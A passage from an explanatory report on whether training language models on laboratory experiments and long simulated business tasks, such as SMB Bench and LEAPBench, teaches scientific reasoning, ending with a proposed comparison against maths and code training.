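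Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little from true results in the same set-up. About 45 percent of the genes it proposed weren't in the collection, and the software replaced them with random ones. The newer model made this mistake 9 percent of the time. The researchers think better instruction-following is one likely reason for the improvement, though the newer model also differed in other ways.

These 800 experiments replayed stored measurements and involved no new cell cultures. Repeated tests of a gene always gave the same result, without the noise and batch effects of a real laboratory campaign. The model could also succeed partly by choosing genes with names similar to its hits, since such genes often work together, and its prompt listed the most common name prefixes among those hits. The researchers work for Owkin, whose article *towards ai scientists that learn from the lab* presents the same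 results as a step towards AI that guides drug discovery.

A much larger collection of experiments suggests that both earlier studies were partly right. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,389 past CRISPR screens, which disable many genes and measure the effects, and tested methods on 20 screens more recent than the training data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many relevant genes as random choice when it saw the results, and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. For GLM-5.1, a model with public weights, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Both models used the results but kept more than 90 percent of their performance without them.

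The difference between the studies may come from how much relevant knowledge the models started with. Edwards and colleagues described each screen in ordinary language, including the type of cell and the treatment, which gives a model trained on a lot of text useful information to start from. Wainrib and colleagues named the target with a technical label for one measured feature of a cell. Prior knowledge probably helped less there, so the model had more to learn from the results.

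Prior knowledge can also make models perform worse. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 55 tasks in which a model proposes a design, receives a score and tries again, up to 30 times. Most of the tasks come from biology, such as improving a cell culture, and the scores come from a predictor trained on published data. According to Pareto's *Introducing LEAPBench*, models often did worse on the biology tasks when they knew what the variables meant. On six tasks where the most common choice in the literature wasn't the best one, they tended to stick with it even when another choice scored better.

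No model reliably beat a standard statistical optimiser when neither had any information about the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, winning on 64 percent of tasks. A laboratory that only wants to tune known variables may therefore have little reason to teach a language model this skill.

There is less evidence on choosing informative experiments. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), seven models averaged 14.81 out of 30 when planning research studies. They did better at deciding which kinds of experiment a paper needed than at choosing suitable datasets, comparisons and measures. A search tool made no significant difference for five of the seven.

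A separate program can choose which experiments to run. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a language model proposes several hypotheses, and an algorithm selects experiments that would distinguish between them. In simulations, this method recovered the hidden rules more often and with fewer experiments than earlier methods. The selection rule is part of the software, so the model didn't have to learn it.

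### A wholesaler with delayed consequences

The most detailed test of acting on delayed effects uses a simulated business rather than a laboratory. In SMB Bench, from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, a model is in charge of buying fresh produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, in which the model can search the company's records, read its own notes, order stock and decide which customers to protect from shortages. The score is the change in the business's value by the end of the 90 days.

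Past decisions affect what the model can see. If the shelves are empty, customers leave without buying, and the sales records don't show how much they wanted. In some versions, restaurants and caterers that receive short deliveries reduce their orders weeks later. The model can prevent these short deliveries by having the company buy missing goods locally each morning, but this costs about 2.5 times the usual price and uses up cash.

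Each of the six businesses has three versions that look identical to the model on the first day. Customers reduce their orders in two of the versions, but not in the normal one. In one of those two, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. Sixteen models completed 859 valid runs.

| Buyer | Average profit per 90-day quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
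| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Only three of the 16 models beat the fixed rule on average. That rule estimates demand from the past two weeks and orders from the cheapest supplier. The scripted expert protects all customers from the start and keeps more stock in reserve.

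The models often identified a problem but did not act on it. The researchers found 136 cases in which a model wrote a demand forecast for a product. In 107 of them, or 78.7 percent, it stocked less than 60 percent of its own forecast. After broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage but kept ordering too little, and it ran out on nine of the next ten days.

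Nine of the models completed 323 quarters in which customers responded to shortages. In 69 of these, or 21.4 percent, the model wrote that orders were falling because it had delivered less than customers ordered. It both wrote this and extended protection to every customer within three mornings in only 12 quarters, or 3.7 percent of the 323. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but never extended protection to every customer that quickly.

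The 3.7 percent figure somewhat understates the models' ability, because some had protected most customers before there was anything to diagnose. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected all customer orders and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5 percent. Still, 57 of the 69 correct diagnoses didn't lead to full protection within three mornings. After day 14, none of the nine models clearly increased its protection more in the customer-loss version than in the normal one.

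In one run, Gemini 4 Argon showed what good experimental reasoning would look like by running a small controlled experiment and acting on the result. It protected two customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the four unprotected customers, whose orders had roughly halved, and protected those four the same morning.

### What training changed

The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B on four of the businesses. They restored a saved morning between days 60 and 85 and let the model finish the quarter four times. Each continuation received a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the archived run from the same morning, and 0 otherwise. Training used 64 continuations over four updates. They then tested the model on a business it hadn't been trained on.

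| Result over 12 test quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised demand hidden by empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Protected every customer from the first day | 10 of 12 quarters | 12 of 12 |
| Withdrew protection during the quarter | 5.8 times per quarter | 1.0 times |
| Lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 quarters | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model much steadier but barely changed its understanding of hidden demand. The trained model was better at sticking to the policy of protecting every customer from the first day, but it didn't have to discover this policy because the test instructions gave it to both versions. Average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about $800 to a rise of about $3,800.

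The trained model also showed a different weakness when protecting customers. It kept too little stock and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 90 percent of that money went on goods the model could have ordered earlier from ordinary suppliers on credit. Training began on day 60 of the quarter or later, so the model never practised building up stock before then.

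An earlier attempt provides some of the best evidence that long tasks can teach something short ones don't. The researchers first optimised a daily score for restocking individual products. The score rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell because delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash linked each day's decisions to later ones. A reward for the whole quarter at least pointed the model towards profit. This supports using long episodes, but not necessarily physical ones, since a computer can simulate the whole quarter.

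Laboratory data have produced a clearer case of transfer, but in a small specialised model. Edwards and colleagues trained AssayFormer on 1,349 past screens. It reads a description of a screen and a list of genes already tested, then ranks the untested ones. The final stage of training used GRPO and rewarded the model for using evidence, by counting only hits beyond those it would have found without seeing the results. This raised its score from 3.83 to 4.83 times that of random choice. The score was lower when the researchers rewarded all hits equally.

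AssayFormer also worked on unfamiliar biology. When the researchers removed every training screen of the type they were testing, its score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59. Training on more past screens kept improving it, while increasing the model's size nearly 40-fold made little difference. The best results came when a language model used its knowledge to choose the first three batches and AssayFormer, which was better at using results, chose the other seven. This combination scored 5.67 and found 27.7 percent of the relevant genes after testing about 5 percent of the candidates.

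Teaching the second skill to a language model was harder. Edwards and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to imitate GLM-5.1's choices, which raised its score from 2.65 to 3.56. GRPO on complete ten-round campaigns then raised it only to 3.69, below GLM-5.1's 4.00. Imitation accounted for almost 90 percent of the total gain.

Pareto reports a similarly modest result. The LEAPBench researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than 5,000 recorded attempts at 29 biology tasks, rewarding it for reaching good designs quickly. They then tested it on 21 other tasks, including education tasks, a type absent from training, and it became more efficient on 14. If training had no effect and each task were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least 14 would improve about 9 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

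### New abilities or more reliable ones?

These results bear on a wider dispute about RLVR. Some researchers think it mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, while others think it can produce abilities the original model lacked. As with Periodic Labs' X-ray model, the way to tell is to give the original model many more attempts at the same problems.

The language-model results from 2026 mostly fit the sharpening account, including Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter maths result. In SMB Bench, the trained model followed an instruction more consistently, but its diagnoses stayed the same. Training could only reinforce successes the model already produced, and half of the groups of continuations gave it nothing to learn from. Agarwal's X-ray results may be evidence against the sharpening account, but they still need to be tested with many more attempts.

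Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a research task requires all five skills listed earlier, and a model uses each one correctly 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task once in 3,125 attempts on average, and has only a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes each skill 90 percent reliable, the model succeeds 59 percent of the time. A researcher would probably call this a new ability, although training has only made five existing skills more reliable.

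The practical result for a laboratory would be the same either way, but the distinction matters more for choosing what to train on. If slow tasks mainly improve reliability, developers could get much of the benefit from simulations and old records that train the same habits. They would need new experiments mainly for facts that haven't been recorded.

AssayFormer is the best evidence that training on experimental results can build a new strategy, because it didn't start as a general language model that already had a strategy to improve. However, it performs only one task, and most of its training came before reinforcement learning and used recorded hits as correct answers.

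### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares laboratory tasks with maths and code as training for the same model. A fair comparison would train separate copies of one model on each kind of task, using the same amount of computing, and test them all on scientific work that none had seen.

With the same amount of computing, the copies would receive very different numbers of rewards. If a laboratory episode takes a million tokens and a maths answer takes 10,000, the computing for 51,200 laboratory episodes would be enough for about 5.1 million maths answers, nearly as many as R1-Zero trained on. Another copy should therefore train on only 51,200 maths and code problems, to separate the effect of the task from that of the number of rewards.

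| Training | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks scored by their final measurement | What slow physical results teach |
| Maths and code, same computing | Whether the cheaper alternative teaches as much |
| Maths and code, same number of scored attempts | Whether each laboratory result teaches more |
| Laboratory tasks with shuffled measurements | Whether the results matter or only practice with the format |

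The tests should measure each of the five skills separately, because a single overall score could hide a gain in one and a loss in another. They should include experiments whose results are newer than the training data. Some should also hide the variable names, as LEAPBench does, so that a model can't score well just by remembering more chemistry. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) scores models on whole research projects as well as single questions, which offers a way to cover longer work.

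The comparison would need about 390 independent test problems per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50 to 60 percent. The developer would also have to repeat each training run, because a single run can turn out well or badly by chance. The measurements for one laboratory run would cost $2 million, as calculated earlier.

A cheaper first version could replay old experiments, since the model learns nothing from the wait itself. Wainrib and colleagues suggest using their Cell Painting data as a training environment, and Edwards and colleagues' screens would provide a larger and more varied one. Researchers could add realistic noise to the stored results and penalise the model for each test, so it would have to practise allowing for error and deciding when to stop. If a copy trained this way did no better on new experiments than one trained on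 maths and code, there would be much less reason to spend $2 million on measurements to teach general scientific skills.
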